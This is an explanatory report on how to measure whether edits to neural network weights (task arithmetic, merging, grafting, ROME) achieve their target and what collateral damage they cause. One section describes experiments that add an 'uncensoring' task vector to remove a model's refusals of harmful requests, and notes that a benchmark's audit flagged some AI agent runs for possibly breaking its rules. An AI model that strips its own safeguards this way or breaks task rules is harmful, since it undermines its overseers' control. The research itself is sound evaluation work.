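# How to tell whether editing a model's weights worked: measuring the intended change and the collateral damage

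## What does it mean to edit a model by transferring parameters?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the training data. Model editing changes the weights after training to alter what the network does. In one family of methods, called parameter transfer, the new weights (or the changes to the old ones) come from another model. These edits take little computation, and some need only one addition per weight, but it is much harder to find out whether they worked.

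*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses "editing" for anything done to a model after its first stage of training, including further training. For measurement, it is more helpful to define an edit narrowly, as a change that someone makes to the weights without ordinary retraining.

### Weights, layers and the stages of training

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part, made up of several parallel "heads", brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector,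 and the model computes the probabilities from the vector that leaves the last layer. Most of the weights are in the matrices (tables of numbers) that these parts multiply the vectors by. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion weights.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, describe two main stages in training a language model. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which produces a base model that continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then adapts the base model, either by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on examples of the wanted behaviour, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually changes them only slightly, and most parameter transfer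 works with that small change.

### Task vectors and the edit rule

To isolate the movement, subtract. Ilharco and colleagues define a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from, taken number by number:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

Here θ stands for the whole list of weights. The edit rule adds a multiple of this vector to some model:

θ_new = θ_old + λτ

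The multiplier λ, called the scaling coefficient, sets the strength of the edit. A positive λ should add the effects of the fine-tuning to the model, and a negative λ should remove them.

Suppose a pretrained model has only three weights. One copy is fine-tuned on arithmetic and another on French. The first edit adds half the arithmetic vector to the French model, and the second subtracts the whole arithmetic vector from the pretrained model.

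| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic model | 0.70 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| Task vector (arithmetic minus pretrained) | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| French model | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Addition: French model + 0.5 × task vector | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.80 |
| Subtraction: pretrained model − 1 × task vector | 0.30 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Weight 3 doesn't change in either edit because the arithmetic training didn't change it. Weight 1 of the French model rises from 0.60 to 0.70 for every input, including French sentences, because the rule doesn't limit the change to arithmetic.

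Adding a task vector to its own pretrained model with λ = 1 rebuilds the fine-tuned model. Other edits give weights that no training run has produced. Subtracting the vector, for example, relies on the assumption that moving the weights in the opposite direction weakens the skill learned in fine-tuning and changes little else. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector to try to make the model less toxic. Judging how well this worked requires measuring both toxicity and ordinary fluency.

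Task vectors can also be combined. Ilharco and colleagues built a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on plain text prediction on Yelp, and subtracted the equivalent vector for Amazon. With the smallest model they tried, accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 88.6% from training on Amazon labels alone and 91.1% from training on Yelp labels.

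### Merging, grafting and moving between versions

Merging applies the edit rule to several donors at once. Each fine-tuned model supplies a task vector, each vector gets a coefficient, and the sum goes onto the shared pretrained weights θ₀:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Tτ_T

Ilharco and colleagues merged eight image classifiers in this way, and their best merged model kept on average 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy. Some loss is expected because two vectors may change the same weight in opposite directions. Later methods try to reduce this conflict. TIES-Merging discards small changes and, at each weight, keeps only those that agree in sign. DARE drops a random share of the changes and scales up the rest. These refinements do not always help. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), plain task arithmetic improved steadily as more models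 were merged, while TIES-Merging stayed close to the base model's performance. Results also depend on how the models were trained. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), merging improved performance for models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but every merging method tried on models trained with reinforcement learning made performance worse.

The coefficients make a large difference, and finding good ones takes data. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set aside a tenth of the training examples, as is usual for choosing coefficients, but used them to train the merged model's weights directly. This beat the best coefficients they could find for all four merging methods they tested. On image tasks, training the pretrained model on the same examples, with no donors, beat three of the four methods with tuned coefficients. Training the merged model worked better still,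 so the donors did contribute something. But the result makes it hard to credit a merge with the whole of a gain, since the tuning data alone might have produced much of it.

Grafting, or transplanting, copies whole parts of one model, the donor, into another. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a reasoning model with its base model on 87 mathematics problems to find the layers where internal representations had shifted most. They then copied every parameter in one unbroken run of layers, between 15 and 35% of the stack, from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design, with no training afterwards. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied individual matrices instead. They ran both models on the same problems, measured how strongly each matrix responded, ranked the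 matrices by the difference between the models, and overwrote the top 8 to 128 with the donor's.

Grafting is a special case of the edit rule. Copying a layer is the same as adding the difference between donor and recipient with a coefficient of 1 in that layer and 0 everywhere else. Choosing where to graft plays the same role as choosing λ in task arithmetic, and in both of these studies the researchers chose the location by looking at data. A grafted layer also has to process inputs from neighbouring layers it wasn't trained with. If the recipient then performs better, it is still unclear whether the graft added an ability or unblocked one that was already there.

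The third operation carries a task vector from one version of a model to another, so that developers don't have to repeat expensive fine-tuning for each new base model. Lin and colleagues took the difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The edit raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, from 36.4 to 83.3, compared with 80.5 for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On IFEval alone, the edit would look as good as real fine-tuning, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.8 to 65.1, while Meta's model reached 72.9.

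### Why donor and recipient need a common past

All these operations pair weights by position, so each weight in the donor needs a counterpart in the recipient. The two models therefore normally need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and sizes of parts. For grafts, Yoon and colleagues call two matrices compatible if they have the same name and shape.

Transferring parameters between models requires more than matching shapes, because a position in the weight file has no fixed meaning. If you swap two neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with the weights that read from them, the network computes the same function, but many of its numbers are in different places. A simple network with L hidden layers of n neurons has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements, or 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten neurons (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). *A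 Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes that preserve the function, such as rescalings that a later normalising step cancels. Two models trained from different random weights end up with unrelated arrangements, so adding one's task vector to the other combines numbers with unrelated roles. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model avoid this problem because their neurons largely keep the roles that pretraining gave them.

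A common start also keeps models close together. Training lowers an error score called the loss, and copies of one pretrained model tend to end up in the same region of low loss. The loss along the straight line between two such copies often never rises much above that of the worse copy, a property called linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng show that the loss of the simplest merge, the plain average of two models, can exceed the mean of their losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between them. The guarantee is therefore much tighter for models that have moved little from a shared start.

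Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, tested transfer without a shared starting point, using two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, the recipient classified 49.41% of images correctly before the edit and 49.58% after it. Fine-tuning the recipient itself would have raised its accuracy to 98.70%.

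Transfer also depends on how much of their training the two models share. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints (saved states) from the pretraining of a single model, OLMo 2 7B, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. Before fine-tuning, the last checkpoint solved 65.5% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Adding the task vector from a checkpoint 6,000 training steps earlier raised this to 77.1%, slightly more than the 75.5% achieved by direct fine-tuning. Adding the vector from the earliest checkpoint instead lowered it to 19.6%, even though both vectors came from the same pretraining run and the same fine-tuning data.

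Several groups have tried to get around the condition, with partial success. In the EuroSAT experiment, Rinaldi and colleagues (2025) also tried keeping only the changes whose sign agreed with the recipient's own fine-tuning, and accuracy rose to 95.06%. The donor's vector therefore contained much that the recipient could use, but selecting it this way required the fine-tuning that the transfer was meant to avoid. When they instead estimated the signs from five labelled images per class, accuracy was 66.05%.

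Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) extended the transfer to models of different widths in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*. They find the rotation that best maps one model's internal activity onto the other's, then rotate the task vector to match. Average accuracy on eight image tasks rose from 58.76% to 66.60%, compared with 90.39% for fine-tuning.

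Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, transfer a change in function rather than weights. They record how fine-tuning changes a donor's similarity scores between images and text labels, then solve for an edit to the recipient that reproduces the change. Their transfers keep 74 to 80% of the gain that the same method achieves with a record from the recipient itself, which is a lower bar than full fine-tuning. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (2026) also moves from parameters to function, arguing that methods for aligning parameters are heuristic and do not guarantee that a transferred vector is still informative.

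### Edits without a donor

In a direct edit, someone computes the weight change from the desired result instead of taking it from a donor. The best-known method is ROME, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced to rewrite single facts, for instance to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

ROME treats one feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table. A vector that represents the subject, the key, goes in, and a vector that carries facts about the subject, the value, comes out. The method first finds the key for "Space Needle" by averaging the model's internal activity over short texts that end with those words. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Last, it writes the pair into the matrix:

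W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the key, Λ is a column of numbers proportional to the gap between the wanted value and the current one, and C summarises the keys that the matrix usually receives. The added term is called "rank-one" because it is one column times one row. The formula makes the new key return exactly the new value and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so "other stored pairs" means those represented in that sample.

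Simpler direct edits rescale particular weights or set them to zero. Pruning also sets weights to zero, but usually to make a model smaller or faster.

With or without a donor, the editor has to run the edited model to find out how it now behaves. Knowing exactly which weights changed is not enough, because each weight affects how the model processes many unrelated inputs. A donor's own score shows roughly how much there was to transfer, but it doesn't help measure the side effects.

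### Targets and instruments

What to measure depends on the edit's target. The target may be a fact with a short right answer, such as the location of the Space Needle. One correct reply is weak evidence that the edit worked, so Meng and colleagues report three scores: efficacy (whether the model reproduces the edited statement), paraphrase (whether it gives the same fact when the wording changes) and specificity (whether an unrelated fact stays as it was).

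A model can have a capability, such as solving word problems, to varying degrees, and measuring it takes many test items. The model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capability, such as answering in the wrong format.

Behavioural tendencies are the hardest to score, because there are no right answers to count. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) describes task vectors for high and low levels of five personality traits. The researchers interviewed the edited models with a 44-item personality questionnaire and had a GPT model rate the replies from 1 to 5. They also asked each model to describe itself in 300 words and counted features of its language. When they merged vectors for all five traits with one common method, the strength of the edit correlated with the questionnaire ratings at 0.65 on average, but with the language features at 0.30. Both measures were applied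 to the same edited models, so how well the method appears to work depends a good deal on the measure used.

Four instruments recur throughout this research:

- **Benchmark accuracy** is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly.
- **Perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts real text: a perplexity of 16 means that it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.
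- A **control task** is a test unrelated to the target, on which a clean edit should leave the score alone; for their image models Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.
- A **held-out test** consists of items that nobody used to build, tune or select the edit, such as the 413 problems that remained after Lee and colleagues had used 87 of a set of 500 to choose their layers.

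The last two are easy to leave out, but without them a strong edit and a destructive one can look alike. Sun and colleagues found that instruction-following held steady when they added one personality vector, but dropped when they combined five and the coefficients summed to more than 2. They would not have seen this drop from the questionnaire alone. Evaluating any weight edit therefore requires checking both whether the target changed and what else changed.

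## Why must success and damage be measured together?

Suppose someone wants to stop a language model from writing toxic text and replaces all its weights with random numbers. The model now produces gibberish, so a toxicity classifier flags nothing and the edit gets a perfect score for removal. If they leave the model unchanged instead, every test for side effects finds no damage. A useless edit can get a perfect score on either measure alone, so both are needed to rule out these two cases.

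Real experiments can produce something close to the ruined model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted data. When Ilharco and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Large using toxic comments, the share of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic fell from 4.8% to zero. But perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion. The toxicity measurement no longer meant much either, since the classifier's average score rose from 0.06 to 0.45 even though none of the outputs counted as toxic.

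### Why an edit reaches other inputs

An edit changes the same weights for every input, but inputs differ in how much they depend on those weights. The gradient of the output measures this dependence. For one input x, it lists how fast the output would change as each weight increased. After a small edit τ, the output is approximately

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here f(x; θ₀) is the output of a model with weights θ₀ on input x, and ∇f is the gradient. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This is a first-order approximation, so it ignores how the gradient changes as the weights move.

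The arithmetic vector from the earlier three-weight example is (+0.20, −0.10, 0.00). On an input with gradient (1, 2, 5), its product with the gradient is 0.20 − 0.20 + 0 = 0, so the output doesn't change, even though the edit changes two weights that the output depends on. On an input with gradient (1, 0, 5), the output rises by 0.20. The damage depends on this product for each input, so you can't determine it from the size of the edit or the number of weights it changes.

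With a scaling coefficient, the shift becomes λ times the product. To first order, doubling λ doubles the change on the target and on everything else, so a stronger edit is no more selective than a weak one. It can still look selective if we measure accuracy, because a classifier's answer changes only when the shift is large enough to give a different label the highest score.

Ideally the product would be zero on every input that the edit should leave alone. The name for this ideal is weight disentanglement. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, define it for a model with several task vectors τₜ, each with its own coefficient αₜ:

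f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x belongs to task i

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

On task i's inputs, only vector i has any effect, and on unrelated inputs the model behaves as it did before. Under the first-order approximation, the top line holds for a pair of tasks i and j when τⱼ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x of task i, where τⱼ is task j's vector. The bottom line matters most for subtraction because it means there is no collateral damage.

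Real models fall short of this, and in 2023 Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues introduced disentanglement error to measure by how much. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes it as a comparison between a model that contains one task vector and a model that contains two. The error is the share of the first task's inputs on which the two models give different answers, plus the equivalent share for the second task. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the error for an image model was minimal only in a small region around the pretrained weights, which would explain why the best scaling coefficient is usually below 1.

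Liu and colleagues tried to reduce interference between task vectors by changing the fine-tuning that produces them. They assume that the gradient on a task's inputs points roughly along that task's own vector. If so, the interference between two tasks depends on the angle between their vectors and vanishes when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that pushes the columns of each layer's weight change towards being orthogonal to one another. The penalty is computed for one task at a time, so it can't directly force the vectors of different tasks to be orthogonal. Liu and colleagues argue that it makes this likely, and the vectors they measured did become less similar.

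They tested subtraction on eight image tasks with three sizes of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to text labels. ImageNet was the control task, and the edited model had to keep at least 95% of its original accuracy there. With ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest model, OrthoReg improved both measures, lowering average accuracy on the removed tasks from 25.05% to 18.55% and raising ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 63.91% to 64.07%.

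The largest gain is harder to interpret. On the largest model, with fine-tuning restricted to the attention parts, adding OrthoReg lowered accuracy on the removed tasks from 24.85% to 14.67%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.42% to 75.40%. The unedited model scored 77.44% on ImageNet, so the 95% rule would have allowed a drop to about 73.6%. The edit without OrthoReg stayed well above that minimum, so a stronger subtraction might have closed part of the gap on the removed tasks.

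OrthoReg helped much less when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a linearised model, for which the first-order formula is exact. On the largest model, accuracy on the removed tasks was 8.36% with or without OrthoReg. At all three model sizes, accuracy on the removed tasks was also lower after linearised fine-tuning than after the other kinds of fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. But linearised fine-tuning can double memory use and take two to three times as long, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* notes that linearised models are less accurate on single tasks to begin with.

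### Subtraction under a damage limit

Ilharco and colleagues established the format of these tests in 2022. They subtracted the toxicity vector from GPT-2, generated 1,000 texts from a prompt that invites controversy, and counted the toxic ones with a classifier called Detoxify. They also subtracted the vectors for eight image classification tasks from CLIP models, one at a time.

| Edit | Toxic outputs, GPT-2 Large | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Accuracy on removed tasks, largest CLIP | ImageNet accuracy |
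|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Subtracted task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 | 19.0% | 72.9% |

The random vector did exactly as much damage on ImageNet as the task vector, but it lowered scores on the removed tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8. This makes the image result convincing, because it shows that the direction of the edit mattered, not just its size. For text, the result is clear only in the larger models. In GPT-2 Small, subtraction reduced the toxic texts from 37 in 1,000 to 25, and a random vector reduced them to 32, but chance alone could produce differences that small.

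The damage figures need more careful reading because the researchers limited the damage beforehand. For images, they tried scaling coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and took the highest one that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For text, they reported the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original, and the edited GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 16.9, right at that limit. These rules guaranteed that the control task would suffer little, so only the target score was free to vary.

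A side experiment shows that the rule affects the target score too. Subtraction had worked poorly on SUN397, a set of photographs of scenes, and Ilharco and colleagues suspected that this was because ImageNet contains similar pictures. They removed the related classes from ImageNet and ran the comparison again. Accuracy on SUN397 after the edit was 48.1% instead of 50.8%, a difference too small to support their suspicion. But the SUN397 test was unchanged, so the difference came entirely from the new control task, which presumably allowed a larger coefficient under the rule.

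### The curve of success against damage

A limit of 95% is reasonable, but so is 90% or 99%, and the ranking of two methods can change with the limit. Ilharco and colleagues give an example in their appendix. The table above compares gradient ascent at full strength, where it looks useless, with subtraction using a tuned coefficient. When they tuned gradient ascent too, by moving only part of the way from the original weights to the ones it produced, it achieved better trade-offs than subtraction.

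A fair comparison therefore requires running each edit at many strengths and plotting success against damage for every run. All the curves start at the untouched model, and many end near the ruined one, so these two trivial solutions are the endpoints. Between them, a better method achieves more success for the same amount of damage.

Park and Cho plotted such a curve for subtraction, continuing well past the useful range and averaging over many pairs of donor and recipient. Their second control task was CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things.

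| Scaling coefficient | Removed task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 58.3% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 58.9% | 47.0% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 34.2% | 21.6% |

Raising the coefficient from 2 to 4 increased forgetting by eight points but lowered the score on each control task by about 25 points. Park and Cho put the useful limit at a coefficient of 1, beyond which scores on the control tasks fall about as fast as the score on the target task, or faster. Someone who measured only the removed task would still choose 4 as the best of the three settings.

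The trade-off also varied between recipient models. OpenCLIP-L lost 27.6 points on the removed task and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, while EVA-CLIP-L lost 38.2 and 8.1. EVA-CLIP-L had the larger drop on the removed task, but OpenCLIP-L's drop was about three times as large per point lost on CIFAR-100. Which edit is better depends on how much damage the user can accept.

Several unlearning papers now report curves rather than results at a single setting. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) runs every method at settings that range from barely changing the model to reaching the intended level of forgetting. It then reports the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run beats on both measures. Tracing a curve takes many runs, so the procedure in *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) starts with the two ends of the curve and places the remaining runs where it is steepest. It averages the result over five random seeds.

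A method can be on the frontier even if it changes almost nothing, so being there is not much of an achievement in itself. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists the methods on the frontier in a test on GPT-2 Medium, which measured how much of the forget set still leaked out and the perplexity on the retain set. DPO is on the frontier with a perplexity of 1.24, although it removed almost nothing (99.88% leakage). GRU is also on it, with the lowest leakage (38.13%) but a perplexity of 79.11. GraphSU, the method the paper proposes, is between them, with 46.83% leakage and a perplexity of 3.27.

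Choosing among these requires a limit on damage. Without one, GRU has the lowest leakage. The paper caps perplexity at 10, which it calls a practical guardrail and not a universal cutoff, and reports that GraphSU has the lowest leakage under any cap from 5 to 50. That is more persuasive than a result at only one cap.

*RULE* (2025) condenses the curve into the area under it, computed for several minimum levels of retention, and treats any model that retains less than 0.4 as collapsed. Without such a floor, the area would count forgetting in models too damaged to use. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, hold damage constant instead. They compare their weight edits with steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity while it runs, and report a 17.2% advantage in safety over the best steering method at matched scores on ordinary tasks. This figure is easier to interpret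 than an area, but it describes only the level at which they matched the methods.

When researchers choose an edit's strength by looking at test results, the edit tends to look better than it is, whichever summary they use. Damage therefore needs a held-out test as much as success does. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) examines subtracting task vectors from models that control robots. Nine control tasks kept an average of 57.8% of their original success rate in one set of runs, but 52% in a held-out validation.

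### What a task vector carries besides the task

Some damage comes from what fine-tuning puts into the vector. Developers often fine-tune a model that already follows instructions, and the new training examples are usually instructions too. A vector for mathematics, for example, may then also contain some general instruction-following, and subtracting it would weaken both abilities. This interference would be especially harmful because nearly every request to an assistant depends on following instructions, so the product in the first-order formula would be non-zero for almost all requests.

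In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to separate instruction-following from the task. They subtract a base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version to get an instruction vector, and from those of the fine-tuned model to get a vector that contains both instruction-following and the task. Then they compare the two vectors layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They take layers with a similarity of 0.95 or more to be mostly about instructions and drop them from the task vector.

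For the removal test, they used a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. They subtracted its task vector from five models adapted to Chinese, German, Japanese, Russian and Thai, and had GPT-4 rate the answers to 330 harmful questions from 1 (safe) to 5. The threshold discarded about 90% of the layers' vectors. Subtracting the remaining 10% reduced harmful answers more than subtracting the whole vector, with the German score falling from 3.60 to 2.57. Scores on ordinary language tests stayed close to the original. The removal therefore did not require most of the task vector.

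It is less certain that the discarded part was instruction-following. The fine-tuned model minus the base model equals the instruction vector plus the task vector. This sum is therefore bound to be similar to the instruction vector in any layer that the later fine-tuning changed only a little. If the two vectors being added are at right angles, the similarity stays above 0.95 until the task vector is about a third the length of the instruction vector. The method may simply be keeping the layers that fine-tuning changed most.

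Chen and colleagues also used different strengths in the removal test, with a coefficient of 1.0 for their own method and 0.8 for plain subtraction. Their addition experiments show how much such a difference can matter. They added an uncensoring vector and a mathematics vector to Google's Gemma 2 9B, this time shrinking the instruction-like layers instead of dropping them. A higher harm score means a more successful edit here, because the uncensoring was intended.

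| Coefficients (uncensoring, mathematics) | Plain addition: harm score | Plain addition: perplexity | Layer-aware: harm score | Layer-aware: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.62 | 10.00 | 1.35 | 10.07 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 3.98 | 10.79 | 2.29 | 10.26 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 3.71 | 11.46 | 3.89 | 10.27 |

With both coefficients at 1.0, the layer-aware edit does less damage but also achieves far less, as expected when most of its layers are scaled down. With 1.5 for uncensoring, it does better on both measures. The fairest comparison is across settings, where the two methods have similar harm scores. The layer-aware edit reaches 3.89 at a perplexity of 10.27, while plain addition reaches 3.98 at 10.79. This still suggests an advantage for the layer-aware edit, though a smaller one than the bottom row alone suggests, and plain addition's stronger mathematics vector may account for some of its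 extra perplexity.

### Combining both in one score

A benchmark that ranks its entrants needs a single number, which means fixing in advance how much damage a given gain is worth. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, do this openly. Their benchmark has 42 tasks in which an AI agent reads, repairs or writes the weights of another network. The agent may analyse the numbers, but it may not train the network, and it can run it only within a strict budget, if at all. The score is

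S = G · e^(−αD) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the gain, which for repairs is the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement. D is the collateral damage, measured as the drop on held-out benchmarks such as MMLU. It can't go below zero, so a chance improvement elsewhere doesn't cancel a loss. The last two factors, u for the size of the edit and c for the share of the computing budget spent, can each lower the score by at most 10%. Marasini and colleagues set the penalty constant α to about 2.23 so that a 10% drop on the damage benchmark lowers the score by a fifth.

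The constant can determine which of two edits scores higher. If we leave out the two minor factors, an edit with a gain of 0.9 and damage of 0.2 scores 0.9 × e^(−2.23 × 0.2) ≈ 0.58, while an edit with a gain of 0.6 and no damage scores 0.60. Halving the constant raises the first score to 0.72 and leaves the second unchanged, so the first edit then ranks higher. The order switches at a constant of about 2.03, not far below the one in use. No experiment could show which value is right, because the constant reflects how much someone minds the damage, and that differs between a hobby project and a medical assistant.

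The minor factors could easily decide the order of the two edits here, although Marasini and colleagues write that these factors only break ties between working solutions. The edits differ by just 4%, and the minor factors together can remove 19%.

Multiplication ensures that an untouched model scores zero, since its gain is zero, but it is less effective at penalizing a ruined model. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 25% right by guessing. If it scored 70% before the edit and D is the raw drop, its damage is 0.45. On a removal task that gibberish can pass, it would still score about 0.37.

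The results vary widely between the benchmark's five tracks:

| Track (number of tasks) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing networks (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
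| Writing networks from scratch (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing without data (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

The best agents can write a small working network without running it, but they are much worse at repairing an existing one. The Claude models do no better than guessing at telling impossible edits from difficult ones. Repair is the track closest to the edits in this report, and its scores are the hardest to compare. GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four tasks on which the other agents mostly scored zero, so its average of 0.571 and Opus's 0.404 cover different sets of tasks.

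All the scores come from one random seed at the default difficulty, with two attempts per task for the Claude models and one for the others. The benchmark also gives zero to any run that its automatic audit flags for possibly breaking the rules, until a person reviews it. The flagged runs included 11 of Opus's 77 and 13 of DeepSeek's 42, and nobody had reviewed any of them when the results came out, so the true scores may be higher. The highest score an agent could reach is also uncertain, because the reference solutions for half of the tasks rely on help that the agents don't get, such as fitting the edit by gradient descent. These solutions prove that a good edit exists, but not that an agent could find it from the weights alone.

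A track average also hides the gain and damage that went into it. Ignoring the minor factors again, a repair score of 0.40 could come from a gain of 0.40 with no damage or a gain of 0.63 with damage of 0.2. A developer deciding whether to use the repaired model would want to know which.

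## Does a high success score show that the edit did what was intended?

Researchers have examined success scores most closely in fact editing, where the target is a single statement and the answer is easy to check. Published methods often score above 95%, but other groups that tested the same methods differently got much lower scores.

### How ROME finds and changes a fact

ROME makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing what one feed-forward matrix returns for that subject. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the right layer. They gave GPT-2 XL a factual prompt and recorded its internal activity. Then they ran the prompt again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, and restored pieces of the original activity one at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the output of the middle feed-forward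 layers had the largest effect, raising the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Among later "locate-then-edit" methods, MEMIT writes many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit limits each change to directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged. Like ROME, both search for a value that makes the new answer as probable as possible after the edit prompt. The standard success score measures almost the same thing, so a high score on that prompt is unsurprising.

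### What the standard scores compare

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they built for the purpose. Each record has a true object, such as Seattle, and a false one that the edit should insert, such as Paris. Three scores give the share of prompts that pass these comparisons after the edit:

| Score | Prompt | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
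| Efficacy | The one used for the edit | P(Paris) > P(Seattle) |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | P(Paris) > P(Seattle) |
| Locality, or specificity | A related subject, such as another Seattle landmark | P(Seattle) > P(Paris) |

Suppose the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.04 and "Seattle" 0.03. The edit counts as a success, just as it would with 0.98 and 0.01. But the other continuations have a total probability of 0.93, so if the model samples words according to their probabilities, it will say neither city 93% of the time. If it always picks the most probable word, it will almost certainly say neither, because some other word is likely to have a probability above 0.04.

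Locality has the same weakness. If an edit cuts the probability of "Seattle" for another landmark from 0.90 to 0.05 and raises "Paris" to 0.04, the landmark still counts as unaffected because "Seattle" remains more likely than "Paris".

Meng and colleagues also reported the average difference between the two probabilities, which shows when successes are weak. On paraphrased prompts, ROME passed 96.4% of the comparisons, with an average margin of 62.7 percentage points. MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight change, passed 65.4%, with an average margin of only 12.2 points. The unedited model passed 22.2% of the efficacy comparisons because it sometimes gave the false object the higher probability.

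### Teacher forcing

Some datasets, such as ZsRE, have no old answer to compare with, so researchers count how many tokens of the new answer the model predicts correctly. They usually do this with teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens when scoring each new one. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, and one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

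Suppose the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and treat each word as one token. A model that predicts "Illinois" gets the first word wrong. The evaluator then feeds it "Massachusetts", and it easily continues with "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was. It scores 75% for an answer it would have got wrong by itself.

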